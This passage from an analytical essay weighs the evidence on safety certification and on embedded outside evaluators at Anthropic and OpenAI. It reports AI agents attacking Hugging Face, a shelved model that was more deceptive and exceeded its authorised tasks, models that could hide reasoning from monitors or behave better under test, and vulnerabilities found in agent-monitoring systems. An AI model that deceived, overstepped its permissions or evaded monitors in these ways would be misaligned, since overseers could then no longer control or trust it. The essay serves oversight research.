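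Commercial success can also put pressure on the safety unit. If a $50 million contract requires a valid certificate, a safety engineer who reports a major fault just before the yearly audit may cause the company to lose the contract. The certificate would then make the safety programme worse by giving managers a reason to discourage the unit from writing faults down.

Certifiers could reduce this danger by treating a fault that the company found and reported itself more leniently than one it had hidden. They could also require the certificate's scope to appear beside every use of the logo, and check a sample of sales presentations during the audit. The safety unit should approve any public statement about its certificate, and should not have sales targets or receive a bonus for passing the audit.

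### A lawsuit and a cancelled release

There is much less evidence of commercial pressure at AI developers than at Boeing, and two recent events involving OpenAI support different conclusions. On 16 November 2026 California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued the company in San Francisco. He alleges that it developed and tested dangerous models without adequate safeguards, creating a public nuisance and breaking the state's unfair competition law. His main example is the July attack by OpenAI's agents on another AI company, Hugging Face. According to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026), he called the attack "the predictable result of an internal culture" that puts growth and rapid development before safety.

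Bonta also claims that OpenAI's public promises about safety are deceptive. The Associated Press reported in *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) that he wants a judge to order the company to change its practices and give up any profits from them. The complaint accuses OpenAI of answering the state's subpoenas with little more than public material and redacted documents, according to The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks*.

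OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, replied that the suit appears to single out one company over a challenge that every major AI developer has identified. He said OpenAI had published technical and independent reports since the attack, strengthened its safeguards and engaged constructively with the attorney general's office.

No court has tested the allegations. Most of those reported so far concern poor containment and monitoring, which could have resulted from commercial pressure or from inexperience with a new kind of system. To show that OpenAI's culture was to blame, the state would need more specific evidence, such as a record of a manager refusing a request for better monitoring because of a deadline. A certifier cannot subpoena such records, but it can refuse to certify a company that withholds them.

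The other event came earlier, on 28 September, when OpenAI announced that it had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Rai (2026) reports in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* that, in internal tests, the model was more deceptive than its predecessor and tended to go beyond the tasks it was authorised to perform. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said it "didn't quite meet the bar". According to the Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'*, the decision came a day before the company's annual developer conference. A new model would have been especially useful to the sales team at that time.

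A certifier should look for refusals like this one, which are better evidence than a written policy. But by then OpenAI had faced months of criticism over its agents, and a model that exceeds its instructions and misreports its work is also a poor product. OpenAI may therefore have had commercial as well as safety reasons to hold the model back. Holding back a model that customers would probably have been happy with would be stronger evidence of the safety unit's authority.

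The lawsuit and the cancelled release may also be compatible. Jain said OpenAI sets a particularly high bar for models it releases to users, while the suit mostly concerns models the company was still developing and testing. A safety unit can have real power over releases but very little over experiments. A reviewer at OpenAI should therefore ask who approved the July tests, whether the safety unit could have stopped them, and what happened to anyone who objected.

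## Whether certified organisations are safer

The histories of two companies, Boeing and OpenAI, cannot settle whether certified organisations generally have fewer accidents. Researchers have compared large numbers of certified and uncertified workplaces, hospitals and websites. In most of these comparisons, it is hard to tell whether a certified factory, for example, has few injuries because of the certificate or because it was already safe and found the certificate easy to get.

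Suppose 50 careful factories have two injuries a year per 100 workers and 50 careless ones have six. If 40 of the careful factories and 10 of the careless ones obtain a certificate that changes nothing, the certified group will average 2.8 injuries and the uncertified group 5.2. The certified factories will have 46 per cent fewer injuries purely because of who applied, which economists call a selection effect.

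A buyer looking for a safe supplier may not need to know whether certification itself makes factories safer. Even if it doesn't, buyers can use it to find safer factories if those are more likely to be certified. The question should matter a great deal to a legislator who wants to make certification compulsory, because the public would then gain only if certification improved safety.

Researchers have two main ways to separate the effect of certification from selection. In matching, they pair each certified factory with an uncertified one that looked similar beforehand in, for example, industry, size and past injuries. In a before-and-after comparison, they measure how much each group changed. If injuries fell from 5 to 3.5 at the certified factories and from 5 to 4.5 at their matches, the estimated effect is the extra fall of 1.0. Even together, the two methods can mislead if something else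 changed at the same time. For example, a new director who cares about safety might apply for the certificate and also replace the dangerous machines.

### Injuries at work

OHSAS 18001 was an international standard for managing health and safety at work, later replaced by ISO 45001. Like the AI standard ISO/IEC 42001, it prescribed processes and set no limit on how much harm a certified organisation could do. Viswanathan, Johnson and Toffel (2024), in *Do safety management system standards indicate safer operations?*, combined certifiers' records for 1995 to 2016 with government injury data for individual American workplaces. The workplaces that sought certification already had fewer injuries and illnesses than comparable ones. Using matching and a before-and-after comparison, the researchers estimate that certification itself reduced injury and illness cases by 20 per cent, and those that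 led to a job transfer or restricted duties by 24 per cent.

This is the most encouraging result for anyone who wants to certify safety programmes, but matching cannot account for differences missing from the data, such as a new director's attitude. Employers also report the injuries themselves. A certified workplace may under-report injuries to protect its certificate, although a standard that requires good records could also lead employers to report more of them.

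Lo, Pagell and colleagues (2014), in *OHSAS 18001 certification and operating performance*, also found safety gains at 211 certified American manufacturers. The gains were larger where operations were complex and tightly coupled (a fault in one step quickly affects the next). All 211 companies were publicly listed, so the result may not apply to small private firms.

The evidence from Spain is less favourable. *OHSAS 18001 certification and work accidents* (Heras-Saizarbitoria, Boiral and colleagues, 2019) used a government survey of 5,147 companies, 1,898 of them certified. Certified companies had 54 minor accidents per 1,000 employees, against 62 at the others. They still had slightly fewer minor accidents after adjusting for industry and company size, but certification, industry and size together explained less than 5 per cent of the variation between companies.

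Fatal accidents showed the opposite pattern, with 0.59 per 1,000 employees at certified companies and 0.05 at uncertified companies. A handful of deaths could produce this gap. The figures appear to be averages of each company's rate, so one death at a company with ten employees would count as 100 per 1,000. That death alone would add 0.05 to the average across the 1,898 certified companies, as much as the entire average for uncertified companies.

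Heras-Saizarbitoria and colleagues also found that certificates were most common in dangerous industries such as construction and metalworking. This is compatible with the American finding that safer workplaces apply, because customers may press companies in dangerous industries for certificates, and the safer companies in those industries may be the first to get them. Comparing companies without accounting for industry could therefore make certificates look worse than they are, while overlooking differences between companies in the same industry could make them look better. The Spanish survey also collected data on each company only once, mostly from interviews with managers, so it cannot show what changed after certification.

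A certificate for something other than safety seems to help less. *Quality Management and Job Quality* (Levine and Toffel, 2010) studied nearly 1,000 Californian companies, comparing those that adopted ISO 9001, a quality management standard, with similar companies that did not. Injury rates fell slightly among the adopters, but the total cost of injuries did not. Adopters were much less likely to go out of business, and the survivors grew faster. A company that expects to grow has more reason to seek a certificate its customers want, so certification may not have caused these business gains or the fall in injury rates.

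Random selection avoids most of these problems. A 1993 rule required California's workplace safety agency to choose some of its inspections at random, and Levine, Toffel and Matthew Johnson compared workplaces inspected this way between 1996 and 2006 with similar ones that were eligible but not chosen. They took injury data from workers' compensation claims and other independent records, according to Capital & Main. ISHN reported that the inspections reduced injuries and their costs, with no detectable harm to the companies' performance. This is stronger evidence that outside inspections can prevent injuries than any of the certificate studies provide. But the inspectors worked for the government, could penalise companies and issued no certificates.

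### Chemical companies that graded themselves

In 1989 the American chemical industry's trade association created Responsible Care, a safety and environmental programme. Five years earlier an accident at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, had killed thousands of people, and by 1990 only 14 per cent of the public had a favourable opinion of the industry. The association's roughly 180 members, which produced most of the industry's output, had to adopt six codes containing more than 100 management practices.

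Companies had to follow the codes but could set their own targets. King and Lenox pointed out in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000) that a company could meet its promise to keep reducing waste by using less paper in its offices. Each company graded its own progress every year and its chief executive signed the result, but no outsider had to verify it. One of the association's board members described the approach as "velvet glove, but no iron fist", and the association had never expelled a member for failing to meet the requirements.

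King and Lenox compared members of the programme with non-members and concluded that opportunism can overcome even strong social pressure, and that self-regulation is hard to sustain without explicit penalties. This contradicted some scholars, who had expected the programme to work without such penalties because chief executives would be embarrassed to lag behind their peers and companies would learn from one another.

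They also explain how such a programme can make matters worse. Without it, companies would respond to public pressure in different ways, and outsiders could learn from the differences. Once every member displays the same commitment, a dirty company looks much like a clean one. After an accident, it can also cite its membership as evidence that it followed accepted practice. Lenox (2004), in *The prospects for industry self-regulation of environmental externalities*, adds that such failures often harm the whole industry, so each company is tempted to leave the effort to others.

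The comparison was still observational. Companies chose whether to join the association, and those with the worst reputations may have had the most to gain from joining. A difference between members and non-members could partly reflect which companies chose to join.

By 2002 the association had replaced the codes with a management system and added a compulsory security programme with third-party verification, according to an industry representative in the Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002). King writes in the Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?* that, according to a federal report, his research with Lenox directly helped the programme achieve its promise. Basta, a trade journalist, called the addition of mandatory compliance and auditing remarkable.

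These accounts show that the rules became stricter, but not that the plants became safer. Even if pollution fell after the change, that would not show that the stricter rules were the cause. Lenox told the Duke Chronicle that the whole industry was becoming cleaner, mainly because of public pressure and more efficient production, so researchers would again need to compare members with companies outside the programme.

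### Hospitals that choose their inspector

Medicare, the American government's health insurance mainly for people aged 65 and over, pays only hospitals that meet federal conditions. A hospital can either have a state agency inspect it or pay a federally approved private body to accredit it. About three-quarters choose accreditation, and the Joint Commission has more than 80 per cent of that market. Accrediting bodies also advise hospitals on how to prepare for their inspections, a service that certifiers of management systems may not sell to their clients.

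*Association between patient outcomes and accreditation in US hospitals* (Lam, Figueroa and colleagues, 2018) compared 3,337 accredited hospitals with 1,063 that had state inspections instead. It covered 4.2 million Medicare admissions for 15 common medical conditions and six kinds of surgery, and adjusted for the patients' illnesses and the hospitals' size, location and type.

| Outcome | Accredited hospitals | State-inspected hospitals |
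|---|---|---|
| Deaths within 30 days, medical patients | 10.2% | 10.6% |
| Deaths within 30 days, surgical patients | 2.4% | 2.4% |
| Readmissions within 30 days, medical patients | 22.4% | 23.2% |
| Readmissions within 30 days, surgical patients | 15.9% | 15.6% |
| Patients' rating, out of five stars | 3.2 | 3.4 |

Only the differences in medical readmissions and patients' ratings were statistically significant. Lam and colleagues set a stricter threshold than usual because they were making several comparisons, and the difference in medical deaths did not meet it. They conclude that private accreditation is not associated with lower mortality, which is slightly stronger than their results support. A difference of 0.4 percentage points would mean one fewer death for every 250 medical patients, and their estimate is compatible with anything from one in 1,000 to one in 125. They found no consistent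 advantage for Joint Commission hospitals over those accredited by other private bodies.

Pellegrini (2019), in *Study on value of accreditation falls flat on methodology, patient focus*, objects that the two groups of hospitals are very different, and that researchers should measure the outcomes accreditation is meant to improve. The first objection is fair. About 93 per cent of the state-inspected hospitals had fewer than 100 beds, compared with 34 per cent of Joint Commission hospitals, and only four of the 1,063 state-inspected hospitals had 400 beds or more. Statistical adjustment for size can do little to correct for this difference when one group contains almost no large hospitals. The second objection is weaker, since patients reasonably expect accreditation to be related to their chances of survival.

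A bigger limitation for drawing lessons about certification is that outside reviewers had inspected every hospital in the study. The results help show whether private reviewers do better than public ones, but they provide almost no evidence about what would happen without either.

Other hospital studies are more favourable. *The impact of hospital accreditation on the quality of healthcare*, a review of research from many countries, covers 24 studies of patients' clinical outcomes. Fifteen found positive effects, five found none, and no study found an overall negative effect. But a count gives a weak study as much weight as a strong one, and several of the hospital studies have obvious problems:

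- A South Korean study, *Association between Accreditation and In-Hospital Mortality in Patients with Major Cardiovascular Diseases*, found fewer deaths from heart attacks and strokes after hospitals gained accreditation. It followed the same hospitals over time without an unaccredited group, so better drugs or faster ambulances could have had the same result.
- *Hospitals accreditation status in Indonesia* found slightly higher death rates at accredited hospitals. Most of the hospitals to which doctors refer their sickest patients are accredited, which could easily explain the difference.
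- Schmaltz, Williams and colleagues (2011), in *Hospital Performance Trends on National Quality Measures*, examined whether accredited hospitals followed recommended treatment more often. According to Lam and colleagues, those hospitals did marginally better. Four of the five authors worked for the Joint Commission, which itself published the measures.

*Patient mortality during unannounced accreditation surveys at US hospitals* (Barnett, Olenski and Jena, 2017) compared patients admitted during the weeks of Joint Commission inspections with those admitted shortly before or after, at 1,984 hospitals between 2008 and 2012. The inspectors arrive unannounced, so the two groups should be much alike. Deaths within 30 days were 1.5 per cent lower in relative terms for patients admitted during inspections, and 5.9 per cent lower at major teaching hospitals, according to HealthExec's *Mortality improves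 during surprise Joint Commission inspections*. Other safety indicators did not change significantly.

Mortality then returned to its usual level. If inspectors came for one week every three years and the benefit lasted only that week, deaths over the three years would fall by an average of about 0.01 per cent. Barnett and colleagues compared inspection weeks with neighbouring weeks, so they could not detect a lasting improvement, which would have lowered deaths in both. Even so, the result suggests that staff can work more safely when watched, and that they stop doing so when the inspectors leave.

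### A privacy seal that attracted worse websites

Selection can also make certified organisations worse than the rest. TRUSTe sold a seal that websites displayed to reassure visitors about privacy. In *Certifications and Site Trustworthiness*, Edelman checked more than 500,000 popular sites against the ratings of SiteAdvisor, a service that warned users about dangerous websites. Of the sites with a TRUSTe seal, 5.4 per cent were untrustworthy, compared with 2.5 per cent of the others. The difference remained after he allowed for the sites' popularity and, roughly, their type.

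Edelman's *Adverse Selection in Online “Trust” Certifications* attributes the poor record of TRUSTe-certified sites to lax checking. Dubious companies have more to gain from a seal than famous ones, and TRUSTe issued seals without checking in any depth whether sites deserved them. Edelman found better results for BBBOnline, a competitor with somewhat stricter requirements. Critics of AI certification should worry most about this failure if certificates are voluntary and cheap, because the developer with the worst reputation would have the strongest reason to buy one.

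TRUSTe (2006) rejected the finding. It said that 12 per cent of applicants failed to earn the seal, and that every successful applicant had to change its policies, practices or website first. If so, the process did lead companies to make changes, but a company can quickly change its privacy policy without changing how it treats its customers' data.

The study has weaknesses. Edelman disclosed that he sat on SiteAdvisor's advisory board. SiteAdvisor's ratings and TRUSTe's seal also covered somewhat different things, so a site could keep its promises about personal data and still earn a bad rating for another reason. And because Edelman compared sites with and without the seal, his figures describe which sites obtained it and do not show that the seal made any site worse.

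### Certificates without the practice

An average can also hide large differences among certified organisations. If certification cuts injuries by 20 per cent on average, it may cut them by 40 per cent at half the workplaces and have no effect at the rest. *Decoupling of Standard Implementation from Certification* (Aravind and Christmann, 2011) looks for such a split among facilities certified to ISO 14001, an environmental management standard. It argues that companies seeking a certificate mainly to look respectable may not follow the standard closely enough to benefit from it.

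Ferron Vilchez (2016) summarises the result as showing that certified facilities that had put little time or money into maintaining their environmental system did not perform significantly better than uncertified ones. Similarly, several hospital studies in the review of accreditation found lower mortality at hospitals that complied closely with their accreditor's standards than at those that complied poorly, though other studies found no such difference. Well-run organisations probably follow standards more closely and also do better for unrelated reasons, so these comparisons may overstate the benefit of compliance. They still suggest that a customer cannot tell from the certificate alone whether an organisation is one of the better performers.

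The worst known case is the fire at Ali Enterprises, a clothing factory in Karachi, which killed more than 250 workers on 11 September 2012. Many could not get out because exits were locked and windows had bars. About three weeks earlier, the Italian certifier RINA had certified the factory under SA8000, a standard for working conditions that includes health and safety. RINA relied on an inspection by a Pakistani firm. In 2020 a Pakistani court found that arsonists had started the fire, but that does not excuse the certificate, since workers need a way out whatever the cause of a fire.

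Anyone walking through the factory can see a barred window, unlike PIP's hidden silicone. A locked exit is harder to catch, because a manager can unlock it for the inspection and lock it again the next day. But workers could tell an auditor in private which doors they use and when they last had a fire drill.

The Ali Enterprises fire shows how little a certificate may reveal about the risk of rare disasters. A factory could have very few cuts and sprains, do well in every comparison of injury rates, and still have a deadly fire. But one disaster cannot show how often such audits fail, so the fire does not prove, as some critics claim, that factory certification is worthless.

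### Which findings to rely on

The best-designed studies concern inspections. California chose some workplaces to inspect at random, and researchers in the Gujarat experiment randomly chose which plants would have independent pollution auditors. Because selection was random, any better results in these groups could not be due merely to safer organisations volunteering. In both places, a public authority could punish what the inspections revealed. King similarly finds that effective industry programmes use outside pressure to discipline members and often have third parties check compliance.

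The American study of OHSAS 18001 deserves the most weight among the studies of certificates, because it compared similar workplaces before and after certification and measured the harm the standard was meant to prevent. It supports the claim that management-system certification can reduce ordinary injuries. The smaller effect of ISO 9001 fits the idea that a standard mainly improves what it covers, but the two studies differ too much in their samples and methods to prove it.

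Other comparisons are too weak to support a conclusion either way. The Spanish figures on fatal accidents may depend on a few deaths, the South Korean study had no comparison group, and the Indonesian one compared hospitals whose patients were not equally ill. Heras-Saizarbitoria and colleagues also cite a study of OHSAS 18001 at six Iranian companies, three of them certified, which found no significant effect. Six companies are almost certainly too few to detect a real 20 per cent reduction.

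### Why AI is harder to study

Nobody could repeat the OHSAS study on frontier developers, because there are too few of them and too few disasters. If certification cut the yearly chance of a serious accident from 5 to 2.5 per cent, researchers would need about 900 company-years of data from certified developers, and as many from uncertified ones, to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference by the usual statistical standards. With ten developers in each group, that would take 90 years.

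It would also be difficult to match certified AI developers with similar uncertified ones. A researcher studying bakeries can find another of the same size in the same state, but there may be no uncertified company that resembles OpenAI. Comparing a developer's record before and after certification would be hard to interpret, because a year later it will be testing and selling more capable models. If accidents rose, certification might have failed, or it might have prevented a larger rise.

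Minor incidents, such as an AI agent exceeding its permissions without doing serious damage, are more common than serious ones and easier to study. But a developer that improves its monitoring will find more of them, so a good safety programme could look worse than a negligent one. Fewer minor incidents would not necessarily mean a lower risk of catastrophe either, just as a factory with few cuts and sprains may still have locked fire exits.

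Workplace safety standards help companies apply remedies already known to work, such as guards on machines and harnesses on roofs, so companies that follow their procedures more closely should have fewer injuries. But researchers are still working out which tests and safeguards work for advanced AI, so following procedures more closely may not make a developer safer.

Smaller experiments are still possible. An overseer could choose at random which of a developer's minor releases receive a thorough outside review, then compare how many faults users report in each group. Reviewers could also plant known faults in test systems and count how many the safety unit finds before and after certification. A higher count after certification would be good evidence that the unit had become better at finding faults of that kind, though reviewers can only plant faults that somebody has already thought of.

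## Outside reviewers inside AI companies

Since 2025 several frontier developers have let outsiders read confidential safety records, and in late 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI agreed to let some of these reviewers work in the companies' offices. The two companies chose the reviewers and negotiated terms with each one separately, so the reviewers differ widely in what they may read, whom they may question and what they may publish.

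### METR's reviews of Anthropic

In the summer of 2025 Anthropic wrote a report arguing that its models Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 posed very little risk of sabotage, meaning a model acting on its own in ways that contribute to a later catastrophe. The report considered nine ways this could happen, such as a model poisoning the training data of its successors. Anthropic asked METR to comment publicly on the argument.

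METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) describes a review that ran from 20 August to late October. A small METR team read the full report, a draft critique by one of Anthropic's teams, samples of test data, and the internal evidence behind Anthropic's decision that Opus 4 had not reached one of the company's danger thresholds. The team could also question Anthropic's staff in a shared Slack channel.

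METR then sent Anthropic an "assurance checklist", a list of assumptions that the company had to confirm or explain. One was that Anthropic had not trained the model in a way that silently reduced a relevant ability. Another was that it had not withheld anything researchers would consider essential for judging the model's dangerous capabilities. METR asked Anthropic to let its employees read the answers, since they would probably notice a false one.

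METR also wanted to interview employees who had not seen the answers, to find out whether their accounts matched. Anthropic asked for volunteers on Slack and let METR contact them and other employees privately. By the time the review came out, METR had interviewed only one person, whose account was not substantially different, and this is very little evidence. If one in ten relevant employees knew of a serious error, a single interview with a randomly chosen employee would have a 10 per cent chance of reaching one of them, while 20 interviews would have an 88 per cent chance.

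The checklist was more productive than the interview. Models like Opus 4 write out their reasoning before they answer, and overseers read this text for signs of bad intentions. If training penalises certain thoughts, the model may learn to leave them out of the text. Anthropic first told METR that it had put negligible pressure of this kind on the model's reasoning. When METR asked for details, Anthropic looked again, found that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of its report. METR had less success elsewhere and could not, for example, directly verify Anthropic's estimates of how much more computing power had effectively gone into the new model than into earlier ones.

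METR agreed that the risk of catastrophic sabotage was very low. Its main objection was that Opus 4 might pursue bad aims by something like instinct, without writing about them, though METR thought this unlikely. The published review lists three significant issues and nine minor ones, none of which changed the conclusion. An earlier version listed six significant and 17 minor issues, and the numbers fell partly because Anthropic had corrected its report.

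Certifiers of management systems are not allowed to suggest remedies, but METR recommended several, including better records of incidents. This probably helped safety more than saying nothing would have. But METR then reviewed later reports from a company it had advised, so it was partly judging the effects of its own advice.

METR also compared the public version of the report with the full one. It found that the redactions were small and, on balance, justified, and that Anthropic had marked each one. Readers of the redacted reports on Facebook's privacy programme had no such assurance. Anthropic checked METR's review before publication because METR had signed a non-disclosure agreement, but Anthropic made no changes.

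More reviews followed in 2026. METR lists two in March. One covered Anthropic's sabotage report on a newer model, Opus 4.6. In the other, a METR employee spent three weeks testing some of the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its own AI agents and found several new vulnerabilities. OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Anthropic cooperated with METR on a larger study of how developers use AI internally, according to 80,000 Hours' *Landmark new METR report*.

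In May, METR (2026) published a review of the part of Anthropic's February risk report about AI systems that automate research. It found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. Anthropic had cited a survey on the use of its models, but METR thought the survey provided little evidence about the overall risk because of its sample size, coarse questions and framing.

Five months later Anthropic gave METR more access than any other evaluator. This is one case, but it is some evidence against the fear that companies will drop a critical reviewer. The May review also had no formal consequence for Anthropic, because METR had no certificate to withhold.

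### Six days at OpenAI

After OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, two METR employees and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research investigated the attack. OpenAI initially let them work on site for two days, then invited them back twice, for six days in all, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026).

The agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. Each of the three investigators would have had to read nearly 4,000 a day to cover them all in those six days. Instead, they used AI agents for much of the analysis, and acknowledged in their report that these agents had "significantly worse judgment and reliability than human researchers". Greenblatt wrote afterwards that these agents' output was often wrong, overconfident or missing key details.

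Future reviewers will probably have to use AI in this way, since AI agents can produce records much faster than people can read them. They could at least measure how often the AI misreads a message. If people reread a random 300 of the messages and disagreed with the AI's reading of 30, readers of the report would know that roughly one reading in ten was unreliable. Reviewers should also avoid using the developer's own model to read evidence about that model.

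In a separate exercise, METR and Redwood each had one researcher at OpenAI from 21 July to 11 August to test the system that monitors OpenAI's agents. CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* describes the terms. The two researchers could read internal code and documentation and speak to some technical staff. Someone accompanied them on site, and they worked on OpenAI's devices, which never left the premises. They found several new vulnerabilities. OpenAI told them it had since fixed all those affecting the safeguards it uses, but they had not verified this.

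OpenAI received a 61-page report, while the public got a broad summary. OpenAI could redact sensitive information from the summary, and the evaluators could not independently reveal what it had redacted. METR and Redwood said they expected more transparency in future evaluations.

These investigations differ from earlier outside testing of AI models. OpenAI has supported independent tests of early versions of its models since GPT-4, and for GPT-5 it arranged tests of hacking and deception, among other things. Evaluators often received a nearly finished model shortly before its release. In *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026), Apollo Research argues that such tests could not have caught the Hugging Face attack, which arose much earlier in development.

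Apollo gives three reasons why final tests are insufficient. A model may do its worst damage while only the developer's staff are using it, perhaps months before release. Much of the risk depends on procedures, such as whether monitoring covers every use of the model and how staff respond to an alarm. And a model may behave better when it detects a test. The first two are reasons to examine the safety programme as well as the model. Apollo hoped to become an embedded evaluator when it published this argument, but the argument applies whoever the evaluator is.

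The Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research organisation, made more detailed recommendations on 21 September in *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*. The paper proposes that developers start by giving evaluators access to three areas: the monitoring of AI agents inside the company, the permissions and security controls on those agents, and the alignment of models (whether they pursue the aims their developers intended). It also recommends continuous assessment, detailed public reports at least every three months, and a clear procedure for escalating concerns.

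### Anthropic's three tiers

The chief executives of both Anthropic and OpenAI promised in September to admit embedded evaluators, but negotiations over the terms were difficult. Both companies sought significant control over what evaluators could publish because they worried about trade secrets, according to *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*, a Reuters report carried by NDTV. A person familiar with the talks told Reuters that Anthropic later became more open.

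On 15 October Anthropic announced terms with METR. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says that evaluators need expertise and independence, which includes not owning shares in the company or depending on it financially. According to Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026), they also need enough access to see how the company trained its models and how the safeguards work, and the freedom to publish what they find.

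Anthropic sorts its evaluators into three tiers. Evaluators in the lowest tier carry out narrow investigations and need the company's approval to publish. Those in the middle tier receive more information and can publish without approval, though Anthropic may require redactions. The top tier adds access similar to an employee's, and so far METR is the only organisation in it.

Six METR employees have Anthropic computers, office space and roughly the same access to internal tools as the company's own risk assessors. Anthropic's staff may talk to them as they would to a colleague working on alignment risk. The METR employees may not see customer data, legally privileged communications or details of the models' architecture.

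Anthropic cannot veto METR's reports on its risks, incidents and safety practices. It can require METR to remove information in narrow categories agreed beforehand, and CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* describes these as covering much the same three subjects. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a removal was justified, without revealing what was removed. Fixed categories are much better than a general right to remove sensitive material, because an embarrassing fact about a missed safety test would not fit any of them.

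The exclusion of architecture could still matter, because an evaluator who may not examine it has to take the company's word on some questions or find indirect evidence. For example, one item on METR's 2025 checklist was that the model does not do large amounts of hidden computation between the words people can see. If it did, overseers would learn less from reading its reasoning.

SecureBio has much narrower terms. It is in the lowest tier and is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report, after a published pilot review of the previous report. The lowest tier lets Anthropic withhold the whole review. Some control over publication is sensible, since a careless sentence about biological weapons could help someone make them, but redacting the dangerous details would address that risk. Anthropic also says it will consider expanding SecureBio's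 access and publication rights after this review, which gives SecureBio a reason not to be too harsh.

Anthropic compares the arrangement to the resident examiners who work inside large American banks. The comparison fits METR's access, but a bank's examiners work for a public authority that the bank did not choose and cannot dismiss. NDTV reports that experts are concerned about independence because Anthropic and OpenAI decide who carries out the reviews.

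### Accenture as an evaluator

Anthropic's other large partner is Accenture, a consulting company that helps businesses and governments adopt AI. According to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), Accenture's AI business, Faculty, will lead the work, testing models and their safeguards and assessing the models' alignment. Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion in this field over five years.

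One billion dollars over five years is a very large sum for independent evaluation. It comes to $200 million a year, enough for 200 AAL-2 reviews at the $1 million minimum given by Brundage and colleagues. The money could also pay to train many of the evaluators the field lacks, and Accenture can recruit far faster than a small non-profit.

But Accenture already had a commercial partnership with Anthropic and earns money when businesses adopt AI. If Faculty reported a serious fault in Anthropic's models, the report could harm a product line that other parts of Accenture rely on. Arthur Andersen was in a similar position at Enron. Accenture is large enough to survive without Anthropic, so the pressure may be weaker than on a firm with one main client. The managers responsible for the partnership would still have reason to want good relations with Anthropic.

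Anthropic acknowledged in its September announcement that there was no settled way to fund independent evaluation, and no standard for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report. A month later it wrote that evaluators should not depend financially on the company they evaluate. How Faculty meets that condition will depend on the contract. A useful safeguard would be to bar anyone who evaluates Anthropic's models from selling services based on them, and not to tie their pay to Accenture's business with Anthropic.

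### OpenAI's four pilots

In September OpenAI published four areas it wanted outside assessors to test and seven principles for their work (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*). One principle gives the company time to fix the problems assessors find before the findings are published. This delay needs a firm end date, because a company could otherwise postpone bad news by promising that the repair is nearly finished.

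On 16 November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced pilots with four organisations. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, OpenAI said the pilots supported its commitments under the White House Accord, a voluntary agreement among AI companies.

Apollo Research will have six people at OpenAI for four months. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) says they will investigate whether models try to undermine their own alignment, or that of their successors. They will test four claims:

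1. Training did not reward such behaviour.
2. Strong tests do not provoke it.
3. Models have not attempted it while OpenAI's staff were using them.
4. Overseers would be able to detect the reasoning behind it.

OpenAI limits Apollo's assessment to agreed claims, models and periods. OpenAI may withhold information for technical or security reasons or to protect intellectual property, but has agreed not to withhold it merely because it is unfavourable, according to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*. Apollo may speak only to employees OpenAI has authorised, though it can suggest others.

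A further rule bars Apollo from publishing what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it (a step called attestation) or Apollo establishes the same fact independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm, Apollo may report the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions. These terms come from Apollo's own summary, quoted at length in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026).

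Attestation keeps gossip and honest mistakes out of a public report, but it gives the company control over evidence that often exists only in people's memories. If an engineer told Apollo that a manager had dismissed a spoken warning, there might be no document to prove it, and OpenAI could keep the account out of the report by declining to confirm it. Readers would then learn only that OpenAI had declined to confirm something.

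Transluce, a non-profit research laboratory, has a shorter, six-week pilot starting in early December to examine how well OpenAI's own tests detect deception and similar behaviour in its models. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes the terms in unusual detail. Transluce's staff may use a handful of models, including at least one otherwise available only to OpenAI's employees, and may read selected tests, many records of earlier tests, and written arguments for the models' safety. OpenAI approves each Transluce participant beforehand. It does not pay Transluce, but it covers computing costs and provides devices and workspace.

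Transluce can ask for more access as it works, and OpenAI decides whether to grant it. Transluce will publish what it asked for, what OpenAI refused, and how this affected its conclusions. It can take disputes to OpenAI's executives and then to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, or raise concerns with the committee directly. The committee also receives the complete, unredacted findings, much as the IIA wants a board to receive its assessor's full results.

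The public version has a serious gap, because Transluce may not publish results about models that only OpenAI's staff use. The Hugging Face attack arose during development, and Apollo argues for embedded evaluation on the grounds that the worst risks may come before release. If Transluce found that OpenAI's tests worked well on released models but badly on an internal one, the committee would learn this, but the public would read only the favourable finding.

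METR will study OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, in which a model learns by trial and error from rewards. It will look for bad behaviour that OpenAI's tests and monitors missed, and can set its own priorities within the agreed access. OpenAI and METR have also tentatively agreed on another test of the company's monitoring.

Goodfire, which studies the internal workings of models, will help OpenAI monitor training and correct unwanted behaviour. OpenAI's researchers are the main audience for its work, though it will publish some of what it learns. Mowshowitz thinks this looks a lot like contract work, and that seems right. He also cites a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire declined. The work may well make OpenAI's models safer, but a company that helps correct a model's behaviour should not also judge the result.

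The table compares five arrangements whose terms are fairly clear.

| Reviewer and company | Selection | Payment and resources | Access | Publication | Right to report refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
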